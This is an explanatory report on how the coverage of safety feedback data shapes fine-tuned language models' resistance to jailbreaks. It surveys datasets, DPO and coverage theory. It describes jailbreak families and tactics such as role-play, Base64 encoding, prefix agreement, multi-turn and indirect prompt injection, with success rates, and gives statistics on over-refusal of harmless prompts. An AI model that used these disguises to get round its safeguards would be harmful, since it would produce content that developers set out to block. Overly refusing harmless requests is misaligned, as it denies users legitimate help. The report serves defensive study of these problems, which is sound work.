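# How the coverage of feedback data shapes the robustness of fine-tuned language models to jailbreaks

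## What are feedback data, jailbreaks and coverage?

A jailbreak is a prompt written, or optimised by a computer, to make a language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Models learn to refuse mainly from feedback data, which are the example answers, ranked pairs of answers and safety ratings that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour after its main training. Coverage is how fully these data represent the range of prompts and answers the model may encounter. A developer can gather feedback on a hundred thousand harmful requests and still have none written in Swahili, encoded in a cipher or spread over a long conversation. Attackers can choose any of these forms, so it matters in practice whether the model refuses such requests too.

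### How models learn from feedback

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model is trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The resulting base model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, illustrates the difference with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which was pretrained on a large quantity of low-quality internet text and then fine-tuned on small, high-quality sets of ideal answers, comparisons between answers, and prompts.

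An example answer is a prompt with a reply to imitate, such as "How do I get limescale out of a kettle?" followed by a few steps involving vinegar. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. For the prompt "Explain tides to a seven-year-old", an annotator might prefer an answer that describes the Moon pulling on the sea to one that opens with gravitational gradients. A safety rating labels a single prompt or answer. For example, the question "How do I kill a Python process?", with a reply that gives the command for stopping a program, is labelled "safe".

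Answers are often harder to rate than that. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) had three people label each of 1,000 model answers as safe, unsafe or uncertain. The labellers agreed with one another only about 75% of the time. They used "uncertain" for cases such as an answer to "Why should guns be banned entirely?", where it is a matter of opinion whether the question is harmful.

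Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the example answers by raising the probability the model assigns to each of their tokens, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model learns what a good reply looks like, but SFT supplies no bad reply to compare it with.

Preference pairs do supply one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of using them, reinforcement learning from human feedback. After SFT, developers train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, to give preferred answers higher scores than rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links scores to choices by assuming that the chance a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean a chance of 50%, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The language model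 then writes answers to a set of prompts, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards answers that score well. A penalty grows as the model drifts from its starting point, which keeps it near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, cautions that the human feedback used in this process can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete.

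Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: for any reward function, a formula gives the best model under the drift penalty. Turned round, the formula expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity that training makes as small as it can:

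$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \ln \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\bigr), \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}
$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and a frozen reference model, usually the model after SFT, gives it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The quantity $s(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, so it measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. A larger $\beta$ strengthens the drift penalty and keeps the model closer to the reference. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two answers' values of $s$, multiplied by $\beta$, into the probability that the pair is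 in the right order. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small, and dividing the sum by $N$ averages the loss over all $N$ pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both values of $s$ are zero, $\sigma$ gives 0.5 and the loss is about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$. Each update makes $y_w$ more likely and $y_l$ less likely, and the effect is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

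In safety training, the preferred answer is usually a refusal. Developers can turn safety ratings into preference pairs. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, for example, collected prompts to which a model had given an unsafe answer, then paired that answer, as the rejected one, with a preferred safe answer from one of two unrelated models. Developers also use ratings to train guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen prompts or answers for harm.

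The DPO loss is an average over only the examples in $\mathcal{D}$, so a kind of prompt that is missing from the dataset contributes nothing to it. The model's behaviour on such prompts is a by-product of what it learned from other prompts.

### Jailbreaks and their families

A plain harmful request asks for something harmful without disguise. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define a jailbreak as an attack that starts from such a request. The attacker takes a request that the model refuses, transforms it and sends the result. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether the answer fulfils the intent of the original request. Xu and colleagues don't show the judge the transformed prompt, because a disguise may change the request so much that the judge can no longer match the answer to it. By this definition, every jailbreak combines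 a harmful goal with a disguise, and a dataset may contain plenty of one but little of the other.

NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, which come from the user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

An attack tactic is a single device, such as a fictional setting or a cipher, and one prompt may combine several. An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that share a main tactic or a method of generation. In general terms, the main families are these:

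- In role-play and persuasion, the attacker asks the model to speak as a character or within a story, or presses it with claims of authority, urgency or a respectable purpose.
- Rewording keeps the request in readable language but changes its phrasing, tense or genre.
- Encoding puts the request into a cipher, program code or distorted spelling, so that its surface no longer resembles the requests in safety training.
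- Attacks through other languages translate the request, often into a language that is rare in the training data.
- Optimised strings are sequences of characters, often gibberish to a human reader, that an algorithm finds by testing which ones make a harmful answer more probable.
- Long-context attacks bury the request in a very long prompt, or place many examples of compliance before it.
- Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation in which each message looks harmless, or steer the model gradually from an innocent opening.

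Researchers sort jailbreaks into families in different ways. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, define seven families by the mechanism that gets past the model's training, such as impersonation, persuasion or obfuscation. Xu and colleagues also list seven types, but define several by how the attacker produces the prompt, whether by searching with the model's internal signals, by having another language model write and revise it, or by mutating templates. A role-play prompt revised by another model counts as impersonation in the first scheme and as an LLM-based attack in the second. Whether a model has been shown to resist a family absent from its training therefore depends on the scheme, since an attack from a new family under one may belong to a familiar family under the other.

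### The axes of coverage

Feedback data can be broad along one axis and narrow along another. Dataset builders most readily label harm topic, such as fraud, weapons or self-harm. Giarrusso and colleagues object that many deployed guardrails rely on such classifications, which record what the unsafe content is but not how the attacker obtained it. Attack tactic is a separate axis because almost any tactic can be used with almost any topic. Language and format form another, since the same request can be written in English or Bengali, as prose or as program code. The number of turns also matters, since a dataset of single prompts contains no conversations that become harmful at the fourth message.

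Harmless look-alikes are prompts that share the wording or form of harmful ones, like the question about killing a Python process. If a dataset lacks them, a model can do well on it by refusing every prompt that contains the word "kill". Some datasets therefore include them deliberately. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) introduced one such dataset, WildJailbreak, which also contains harmless prompts in the form of jailbreaks.

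The last axis is the answers themselves. Two datasets with identical prompts differ greatly if one attaches the same stock apology to every harmful request and the other explains, redirects or helps with the harmless part. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues observe that the refusals in safety DPO tend to form a narrow set, and that this may limit robustness. (Theorists also use "coverage" in a stricter sense, for a mathematical condition on how the answers in the data relate to those the trained model might give.)

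A small grid shows how size and coverage come apart. Take an invented dataset of 10,000 harmful prompts, all of them in English:

| Topic | Plain request | Role-play | Rewording | Encoding | Multi-turn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cybercrime | 3,000 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weapons | 2,400 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraud | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hate speech | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical misinformation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

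Only six of the 25 cells contain any prompts. Doubling the dataset with more prompts of the same kinds would leave the other 19 empty. Adding 19 prompts, one in each empty cell, would cover the whole grid, though one prompt per cell may not be enough to teach the model much. If language is added as a third axis, with ten languages, the grid has 250 cells and 244 of them are empty.

We can make the same count for real datasets. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues built a dataset called Egida by combining 2,949 dangerous requests with 20 attack styles, which gave 61,830 prompts. Its 27 detailed topics fall into nine broad ones, so the grid of broad topics and attack styles has 180 cells. In their experiments, they trained models on six of the broad topics and 11 styles, then tested them on the remaining three topics and nine styles. The training prompts therefore come from 66 cells and the test prompts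 from 27, leaving 87 cells unused. The researchers left these gaps deliberately, to test the models on topics and styles that were not in this training.

A model may still resist attacks that fall in an empty cell. If it has learned to refuse encoded requests about fraud and plain requests about weapons, it may well refuse an encoded request about weapons. Transfer occurs when training on some attacks lowers the success of others that were absent from the training data. Most of the research on coverage investigates how much transfer to expect.

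### Attack success and over-refusal

The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of attacked requests, that yield a harmful answer. These two denominators can give very different rates. Bengio and colleagues report, from developers' own figures on models released up to mid-2025, that attackers with ten tries got past safeguards about half the time. If the tries were independent, a success rate of only 7% per try would produce that result. An average ASR can also hide differences between families. An ASR of 10% across ten equally common families may mean that attacks succeed 10% of the time in each family, or that they always succeed in one and never in the others.

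Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that a model refuses. Some studies count only outright refusals, while *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) also counts partial ones.

ASR and the over-refusal rate need to be read together, because a model can get an ASR of zero by refusing everything, which makes it useless, and can avoid over-refusal by answering everything. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences that brought the ASR of the model Qwen3-8B to similarly low levels but had different effects on over-refusal. When given harmless prompts worded to look toxic, the untreated model refused 53% of them, one defended model refused 66% and the other refused 99%.

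Within a single method, attack success often falls as refusals of safe prompts rise. *TRACE* (2026) describes a defence with an adjustable penalty. Raising the penalty on Llama-3.1-8B reduced the average success of multi-turn attacks from 31.32% to 23.63%, but increased refusals of safe prompts from 12.15% to 47.52%. The undefended model refused 5.48%. This is a large increase in refusals for a drop of fewer than eight percentage points in attack success, although the refusal figures come from only one model.

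The trade-off largely disappears when different models are compared. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful prompts (r = −0.032). A cautious model is not necessarily a safe one. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts but still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts but complied with 29.71% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%. The audit used toxic benchmark prompts rather than jailbreaks, so its compliance rates are weak evidence of how well models resist disguised requests.

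A low ASR can also come from incompetence. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of persuasive jailbreaks in Indian languages, found that models were easier to jailbreak in English and Hindi, which they handle well, than in some languages they handle badly. The lower ASRs in those languages often reflected poor command of the language, so a model may become easier to jailbreak as it becomes more fluent.

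## What do existing preference and safety datasets cover?

The first widely used safety datasets covered many harm topics but few attack tactics. Large public datasets with many tactics appeared only in 2024. Builders of new datasets often reuse prompts from older ones, which can reproduce the same gaps.

### Datasets organised by harm topic

Anthropic released HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless") in 2022. It contains two sets of conversations between crowdworkers and a language model. In the helpful set, about 73% of the data, workers asked for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the harmless set, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of each pair. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined, hoping to get more varied conversations.

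Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset includes prompts that workers wrote to provoke harmful responses. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) used automated clustering to group these prompts and found ten main clusters, including racist language, theft, drugs, privacy and violence. The prompts also vary widely in severity. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no label for severity, so training gives both kinds of prompt equal weight.

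The answers are a weaker part of the dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the answers that workers had preferred as harmless, a tenth of the total. Only 11.8% refused on safety grounds or helpfully explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse. A developer who uses the preferred answers as examples for SFT would therefore teach a model to imitate many bad ones.

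Researchers still train on HH-RLHF. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses it with Qwen3-8B, which was released three years after the dataset, and reports that the dataset has about 160,000 samples.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) drew its questions mainly from Anthropic's red-team conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a model. It kept only the first question of each conversation, which preserved the range of topics but discarded the later turns. The questions average fewer than 14 words, which leaves little room for elaborately disguised requests. Alpaca-7B, a small model, then wrote several answers to each question.

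More than 70 crowdworkers rated the results in two stages. They first checked each question-answer pair as a whole against 14 harm categories and labelled it "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can be opposite, since complete instructions for making an illegal drug are helpful to the person who asked but very harmful.

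The larger version of BeaverTails has 333,963 safety ratings, but several workers rated each item, so the ratings cover only 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs, drawn from 16,851 distinct prompts. The workers' rankings of which answers were less harmful are much noisier than their safety labels. They agreed on whether a pair was safe about 82% of the time, but on which of two answers was less harmful only 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

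Some of the same researchers later released *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which has 44,600 prompts. One model wrote 63.6% of them, and a second, uncensored model wrote another 14%. The team drafted guidelines and examples for each of 19 harm categories and asked for prompts at three levels of severity, a distinction that HH-RLHF lacks. People and AI together labelled 265,000 question–answer pairs by category and severity, and the dataset also has 166,800 preference comparisons.

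Some of the nineteen categories overlap, however. For example, labels for economic crime and white-collar crime often appeared on the same items, with a correlation of 0.55. The scheme also has no labels for attack tactics.

### Crossing topics with tactics

Meta's 2023 report on the Llama 2 models had already described a design with both axes, in which annotators wrote adversarial prompts by combining a risk category with an attack type. The risk categories fell into three groups: criminal activity, hateful or harmful conduct, and unqualified advice on matters such as medicine. The attack types included role-play, false premises, misspelling and languages other than English.

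Outsiders could not check how well they had filled it. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* observed in 2024 that the safety training data of all frontier models was closed, even when developers had published the models themselves. The paper's own dataset, WildJailbreak, was an attempt to give the public something comparable. It has about 262,000 prompts with answers, of four types:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|
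| Plain prompts | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Prompts in the form of jailbreaks | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote the plain harmful prompts, which span 13 risk categories. GPT-4 and Mixtral then rewrote them as jailbreaks, using two to seven tactics drawn at random from a large collection. Drawing tactics at random is sensible because it produces combinations of topic and tactic that a human annotator might never think of.

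WildJailbreak pairs each jailbreak with the refusal that GPT-3.5 wrote for the plain version of the request, so its 132,778 harmful prompts share at most 50,050 refusals. The dataset is also limited because its jailbreak tactics were mined only from single-turn conversations.

### How many tactics?

To collect these tactics, the researchers searched two large public logs of conversations with chatbots, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They took conversations that an automatic filter had flagged as harmful, sent the prompts to a model with light safety training, and kept those that drew a harmful answer. After reading about 200 of them, they wrote definitions for 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through the whole collection, marking known tactics and proposing new ones, and a program merged tactics with similar definitions. The researchers applied the same labelling to samples from other sources:

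| Source | Prompts examined | Tactics found | Distinct tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 500 | 884 | 66 | 1.77 |
| Safety-Tuned LLaMAs (safety training data) | 500 | 911 | 66 | 1.82 |
| Safe-RLHF | 500 | 1,034 | 84 | 2.07 |
| PAIR (attacks written by a language model) | 400 | 1,854 | 162 | 4.64 |
| DAN (jailbreak templates) | 666 | 4,378 | 510 | 6.57 |
| User-written jailbreaks from both chat logs | 16,854 | 105,438 | 5,688 | 6.26 |

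The researchers found 5,688 distinct tactics in users' jailbreaks and only 66 in HH-RLHF, but this is the least fair of the comparisons because they examined 34 times as many user jailbreaks as HH-RLHF examples. Larger samples generally contain more distinct tactics. The user jailbreaks came from two chat logs of similar size. LMSYS-Chat-1M alone contained 2,526 distinct tactics, WildChat alone 3,903, and the two together 5,688, so a third log would probably have raised the total again.

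The number of tactics per prompt is a better basis for comparison because, unlike the number of distinct tactics, it does not grow with the sample size. Users' jailbreaks contain about three and a half times as many tactics per prompt as HH-RLHF. Jailbreaks also show more variety when the samples are similar in size, as the 666 DAN templates contain 510 distinct tactics, nearly eight times as many as 500 prompts from HH-RLHF.

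Density is also an incomplete measure because it doesn't account for variety. A dataset whose prompts all used the same six tactics would score six per prompt. The selection of prompts also widens the gap, since the researchers kept users' prompts only if they had worked against a model but didn't filter the samples of training data this way. Still, these were the datasets publicly available for safety training, and on either measure they contained much less disguise than real users' prompts.

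### How evenly do datasets cover topics and tactics?

A dataset may cover every harm topic and still draw most of its prompts from two or three. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly seven datasets cover 100 categories of malicious intent, from money laundering to false information about voting. Six were existing datasets, including HH-RLHF, WildJailbreak ("WildBreak" in the paper) and harmful conversations from WildChat. The seventh was their own TRIDENT-Core, for which a language model wrote 26,311 harmful prompts while playing many different characters.

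Their measure was entropy, which is highest when every category has the same share of the prompts:

$$
H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = 2^{H}
$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of prompts in category $i$, and $H$ is the entropy in bits. With 100 equal categories, $H$ is $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits. Raising 2 to the power $H$ gives the effective number of categories, $N_{\text{eff}}$, which is the number of equally common categories that would have the same entropy. If half of a dataset's prompts concerned fraud and the other half were spread evenly over the remaining 99 categories, every category would contain prompts, but the entropy would be only 4.31 bits, equivalent to about 20 equal categories.

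HH-RLHF scored 5.51 bits, equivalent to about 46 equally common categories. The existing sets ranged from 5.08 bits (34 categories) to 5.56 bits (47 categories), and TRIDENT-Core reached 6.21 bits, or about 74 categories. TRIDENT-Core scored 0.7 bits higher than HH-RLHF, which amounts to a 60% increase in the effective number of topics.

The comparison somewhat favours TRIDENT-Core because the 100 categories are subdivisions of the 14 broad domains Wu and colleagues used to generate it. They therefore sorted the prompts again under two schemes from other researchers. Under one of these, which has seven categories, 55% of HH-RLHF's prompts fell under violence, compared with 28% of TRIDENT-Core's. HH-RLHF had about 4.2 effective categories out of seven and TRIDENT-Core about 6.5, so TRIDENT-Core's advantage is not only a product of the original scheme. The order of the other datasets depends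 more on the scheme. WildChat was slightly more even than HH-RLHF across 100 categories but slightly less even across seven, because more than half of its harmful prompts were sexual.

Variety of wording is a poor guide to any of this. On one measure of how seldom words recur within a stretch of text, HH-RLHF scored 0.53 and WildJailbreak 0.56, which is almost the same. Their tactics differ far more. Wu and colleagues used the labelling method from *WILDTEAMING at Scale* to find the share of prompts that use each of ten common tactics. For this they replaced TRIDENT-Core with TRIDENT-Edge, in which they had disguised the prompts by one of six methods, including ciphers, program code and translation into less common languages. Four of the datasets compare as follows, in per cent of prompts:

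| Tactic | HH-RLHF | Safe-RLHF | WildJailbreak | TRIDENT-Edge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code words or indirect references | 26 | 44 | 30 | 61 |
| Softened wording | 20 | 32 | 58 | 40 |
| Moral justification | 18 | 29 | 53 | 46 |
| Harm implied, not stated | 9 | 24 | 16 | 31 |
| Discouraging apologies or warnings | 6 | 10 | 26 | 13 |
| Polite tone | 4 | 9 | 21 | 8 |
| Irrelevant detail | 4 | 6 | 17 | 7 |
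| Role-play | 2 | 1 | 23 | 11 |
| Telling the model it has new powers | 2 | 6 | 16 | 19 |
| Request hidden inside another task | 1 | 1 | 18 | 23 |

Prompts contain an average of 0.9 of these tactics in HH-RLHF, 1.6 in Safe-RLHF, 2.8 in WildJailbreak and 2.6 in TRIDENT-Edge (the sum of each column). The disguises in the older sets are mostly mild ones that a person might use without intending an attack, such as a euphemism or an excuse. These sets contain almost no role-play or nested tasks, which are typical of deliberate jailbreaks.

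Language models assigned all of these labels (GPT-4 in the first audit, and GPT-4o-mini for the intents in the second), so any labelling mistakes affect the figures. For instance, 44% of the prompts in Safe-RLHF were labelled as using code words or indirect references, which is odd because nobody set out to write them as jailbreaks. The labeller may have applied the term loosely. The list of tactics also has no entry for a change of language, so the table doesn't show that TRIDENT-Edge includes translated prompts by design. Large differences, such as 1% against 18% for nested tasks, are more reliable than the ranking of two datasets a few points apart.

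### What developers disclose about their own data

Since 2024, several developers of open models have described their safety data, in differing detail. The Allen Institute for AI gives the fullest account, in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its 7B reasoning model learned from about 2.27 million examples in SFT, of which 89,642, or 4%, concerned safety. They came from three public datasets:

- WildJailbreak supplied 41,100 prompts.
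- WildGuardMix, a dataset made for training a guard model, supplied 38,315.
- CoCoNot, which covers requests that a model should decline for many reasons besides harm, supplied 10,227.

The same three supplied 11,881 prompts for DPO. Because the prompts are public, anyone can count the topics and tactics in them, as the two audits did for older sets. The institute took its safety prompts from an earlier project, Tülu 3, and had DeepSeek-R1 write new answers with reasoning, so the range of attacks is the same as it was in 2024.

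Other groups also use WildJailbreak. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) takes the prompts for a safety experiment on Qwen3-4B from WildJailbreak and tests the model on WildJailbreak's evaluation prompts. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) draws a third of its standard fine-tuning mix from WildJailbreak and a sixth from PKU-SafeRLHF. This reuse makes studies easier to compare, but a tactic missing from WildJailbreak may also be missing from the training data of many models.

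*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists the sources of the safety data that the chipmaker NVIDIA used. Two public datasets supplied prompts about harmful content, two others supplied common jailbreak techniques, and NVIDIA added safe prompts for balance. It also varied the answers by topic, so that prompts about self-harm, for example, lead to replies that point to helplines. The paper doesn't break the data down by technique, so readers have to work out the coverage from the source datasets. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports taking 4,000 safety examples from Nemotron 3 Nano, compared with 822,000 examples of using tools in conversation.

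For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a later model in the family, NVIDIA extended coverage to indirect prompt injection. It built a dataset of realistic business tasks with attacks hidden in the text that a tool returns. The attacks fall into four categories: unauthorised actions, changes to data, denial of service and theft of data. These categories are based on the attacker's goal, so they don't show how many ways of hiding an instruction the model encountered.

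Reflection, an American developer of open models, describes its data design in more detail in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It first trained a separate model for safety and general conduct, then used it as one of two teachers for the final model, Beam. Safety examples made up 1.6% of this teacher's SFT data. They covered every harm area in the company's policy and included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For the reinforcement learning that followed, Reflection used five harmful prompts for each harmless one, whereas WildJailbreak has nearly equal numbers. Most of these tasks had a single turn, but Reflection also included longer conversations with at least one harmful turn, and tasks involving tool use.

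By this description, Beam's data cover more dimensions than any of the older public sets: topic, disguise, number of turns, tool use and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It is harder to judge how broadly they cover each one. A share of 1.6% could contain ten tactics or a thousand, and a list of prompt types does not show whether jailbreaks occur in every harm area or only a few. Researchers can answer these questions for WildJailbreak or the Olmo 3 data by counting, but for Beam, outsiders would need the prompts themselves or a table of tactics by topic.

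## Why does a gap in the data become a weakness in the model?

When a kind of prompt is missing from the feedback data, the model's response to it depends on the refusal rule it learned from the other examples, and those examples usually fit several rules. A toy model with two features illustrates this.

### A cue that always accompanies harm

Suppose that a model gives every prompt a score and refuses when the score is above 1:

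$$
\text{score} = a\,h + b\,c
$$

The feature $h$ is 1 if the prompt asks for something harmful and 0 otherwise. The feature $c$ is 1 if the prompt contains a surface cue, say an alarming word such as "kill", and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights $a$ and $b$. The safety data contain only plain harmful requests, which all have alarming words ($h = c = 1$), and ordinary harmless prompts, which have none ($h = c = 0$). The model should refuse the harmful prompts and answer the harmless ones.

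Any weights that add up to more than 1 get all of these examples right. Four such pairs behave as follows:

| Rule | $a$ | $b$ | Plain harmful request | Ordinary harmless prompt | Disguised harmful request | Harmless look-alike |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 2 | 0 | refuses | answers | refuses | answers |
| Cue only | 0 | 2 | refuses | answers | answers | refuses |
| Both needed | 0.6 | 0.6 | refuses | answers | answers | answers |
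| Either enough | 2 | 2 | refuses | answers | refuses | refuses |

The rules disagree only on harmful requests that lack the cue and harmless requests that contain it. Two of them allow a harmful request phrased in euphemisms, and two refuse the question about killing a Python process.

Adding more examples of the same two kinds would not change this. In ordinary gradient training, an example adjusts a feature's weight only if the feature is present. Here the two features always appear together, so every update adds the same amount to both $a$ and $b$, and any difference between them existed before safety training.

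If we add one disguised harmful request, with a refusal as the right response, the model can fit it only if $a$ exceeds 1. This rules out "cue only" and "both needed". The model may still refuse whenever either feature is present, and a developer who tests it only on attacks won't notice that it refuses harmless look-alikes. Adding one harmless look-alike with a helpful answer rules this out too, because fitting it requires $b$ to be at most 1. Two features allow only four combinations, so weights that fit all four examples give the right response to every possible prompt.

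Language models respond to many cues, including language, tense, length and tone. English examples that teach a model to distinguish harm from alarming words don't teach it that harm can also appear in other languages. A large network may also need many examples to learn a distinction that the toy model learns from two.

### Coverage of answers

Theorists have proved a related result about answers. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, asked how well preference pairs must cover the possible answers before training can be sure of producing a good model. They measure coverage with a ratio:

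$$
\max_{x,y:\,\rho(x)>0} \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C
$$

Here $\rho(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$ in the training distribution, and $\pi$ is a model that training might produce. In this analysis, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ also writes the answers that people rank. If the reference model gives a certain answer once in 1,000 tries and the trained model gives it every time, the ratio is 1,000. If the reference model never gives that answer, no finite $C$ can bound the ratio. A small $C$ means that the data contain many examples of whatever the trained model might write.

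Global coverage requires one $C$ that holds for every possible model, while local coverage requires it to hold only for models within a set distance of the reference model. Song and colleagues proved that DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, needs global coverage. They also proved that local coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps generating new answers during training.

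The DPO loss depends only on the difference between $s(y_w)$ and $s(y_l)$. If training lowers the probabilities of both answers by the same factor, the loss does not change, but the lost probability moves to other answers. Song and colleagues' proof uses a case with three possible answers, of which the reference model produces only two. Suppose that the reward implied by the DPO model is 0.01 too low for both of these. With $\beta = 0.1$, each probability is then $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of its ideal value. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, which might be harmful and about which the data contain no information.

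A drift penalty calculated on the model's own output would be infinite here, since the reference model never writes the third answer. DPO doesn't calculate this penalty because it trains only on answers in the dataset. Online reinforcement learning does calculate it, so the penalty rises as soon as the model begins to write the unfamiliar answer. As long as the reward model's scores are bounded, the penalty keeps the drift bounded too.

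With both methods, the trained model is then guaranteed to fall short of the best one by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers. $C$ is the global coverage figure for DPO and the local one for online reinforcement learning. The local figure is never larger than the global one and may be much smaller.

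This worst-case result proves that a bad model can satisfy DPO's training criterion, but it doesn't show how often DPO produces one. Real language models also give every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so the ratio is finite, though it may be enormous. Song and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise text, using DPO with an added penalty for drift on freshly written answers. Adding the penalty reduced drift from 69.0 to 49.0 and raised the summaries' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. They did not design this test to measure resistance to jailbreaks.

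Later work explains the advantage of fresh answers but finds that it doesn't hold for every model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves, for a simplified class of models, that each large enough batch of the model's own answers improves the coverage of the next. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* found that such answers were three times as effective as a fixed dataset for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, another open model. It suggests this is because models benefit from diverse data early in preference training and from high-quality data later.

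The condition $\rho(x)>0$ is the important restriction for jailbreaks because it limits the ratio to prompts that can occur in the training distribution. The guarantee also concerns only average performance on that distribution. A developer could therefore satisfy the global condition for plain English requests and still have no guarantee for the same requests in a cipher. New answers to existing prompts don't fill that gap, although some developers also generate new attacks during training.

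### Two causes of jailbreaks

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes for why models fail on unfamiliar prompts. Theirs is the best-known explanation, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats it as a prominent hypothesis rather than an established fact.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model's abilities extend to prompts that its safety training does not cover. Pretraining text is far more varied than safety data, so a model may learn to read an encoding in which it has never seen a refusal. Wei and colleagues tested 32 harmful requests on the leading models of early 2023 and labelled the answers by hand. Only 3% of the plain requests succeeded against GPT-4 and none against Anthropic's Claude v1.3. When the requests were written in Base64, a standard encoding that uses letters and digits,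 34% succeeded against GPT-4 and 38% against Claude v1.3. GPT-4 could read the encoding but refused less reliably when requests were written in it. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to only 3% of the encoded requests, mainly because it could not decode them.

Competing objectives are the other proposed cause. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. One attack told the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction is harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal seldom follows such an opening. The attack worked on 22% of the requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% when the researchers replaced the agreement with a neutral greeting.

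In principle, more coverage could fix mismatched generalisation, since developers can add examples of each form of prompt they find missing. They would have to keep adding them, because more capable models understand more forms. Wei and colleagues are more pessimistic about competing objectives, which they trace to the training objective rather than the dataset. For example, the reinforcement learning used for InstructGPT rewarded the model for staying close to its starting point and for predicting pretraining text, even while it learned to be safe. Adding refusals to the data would not remove the conflict between those rewards and safety.

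Data may also help with competing objectives. In "Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?", popular role-play jailbreaks, which the paper says exploit competing objectives, succeeded on up to 75% of requests to GPT-4, but every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3. The paper cites evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, which suggests that enough examples of one kind of conflict can teach a model how to resolve it.

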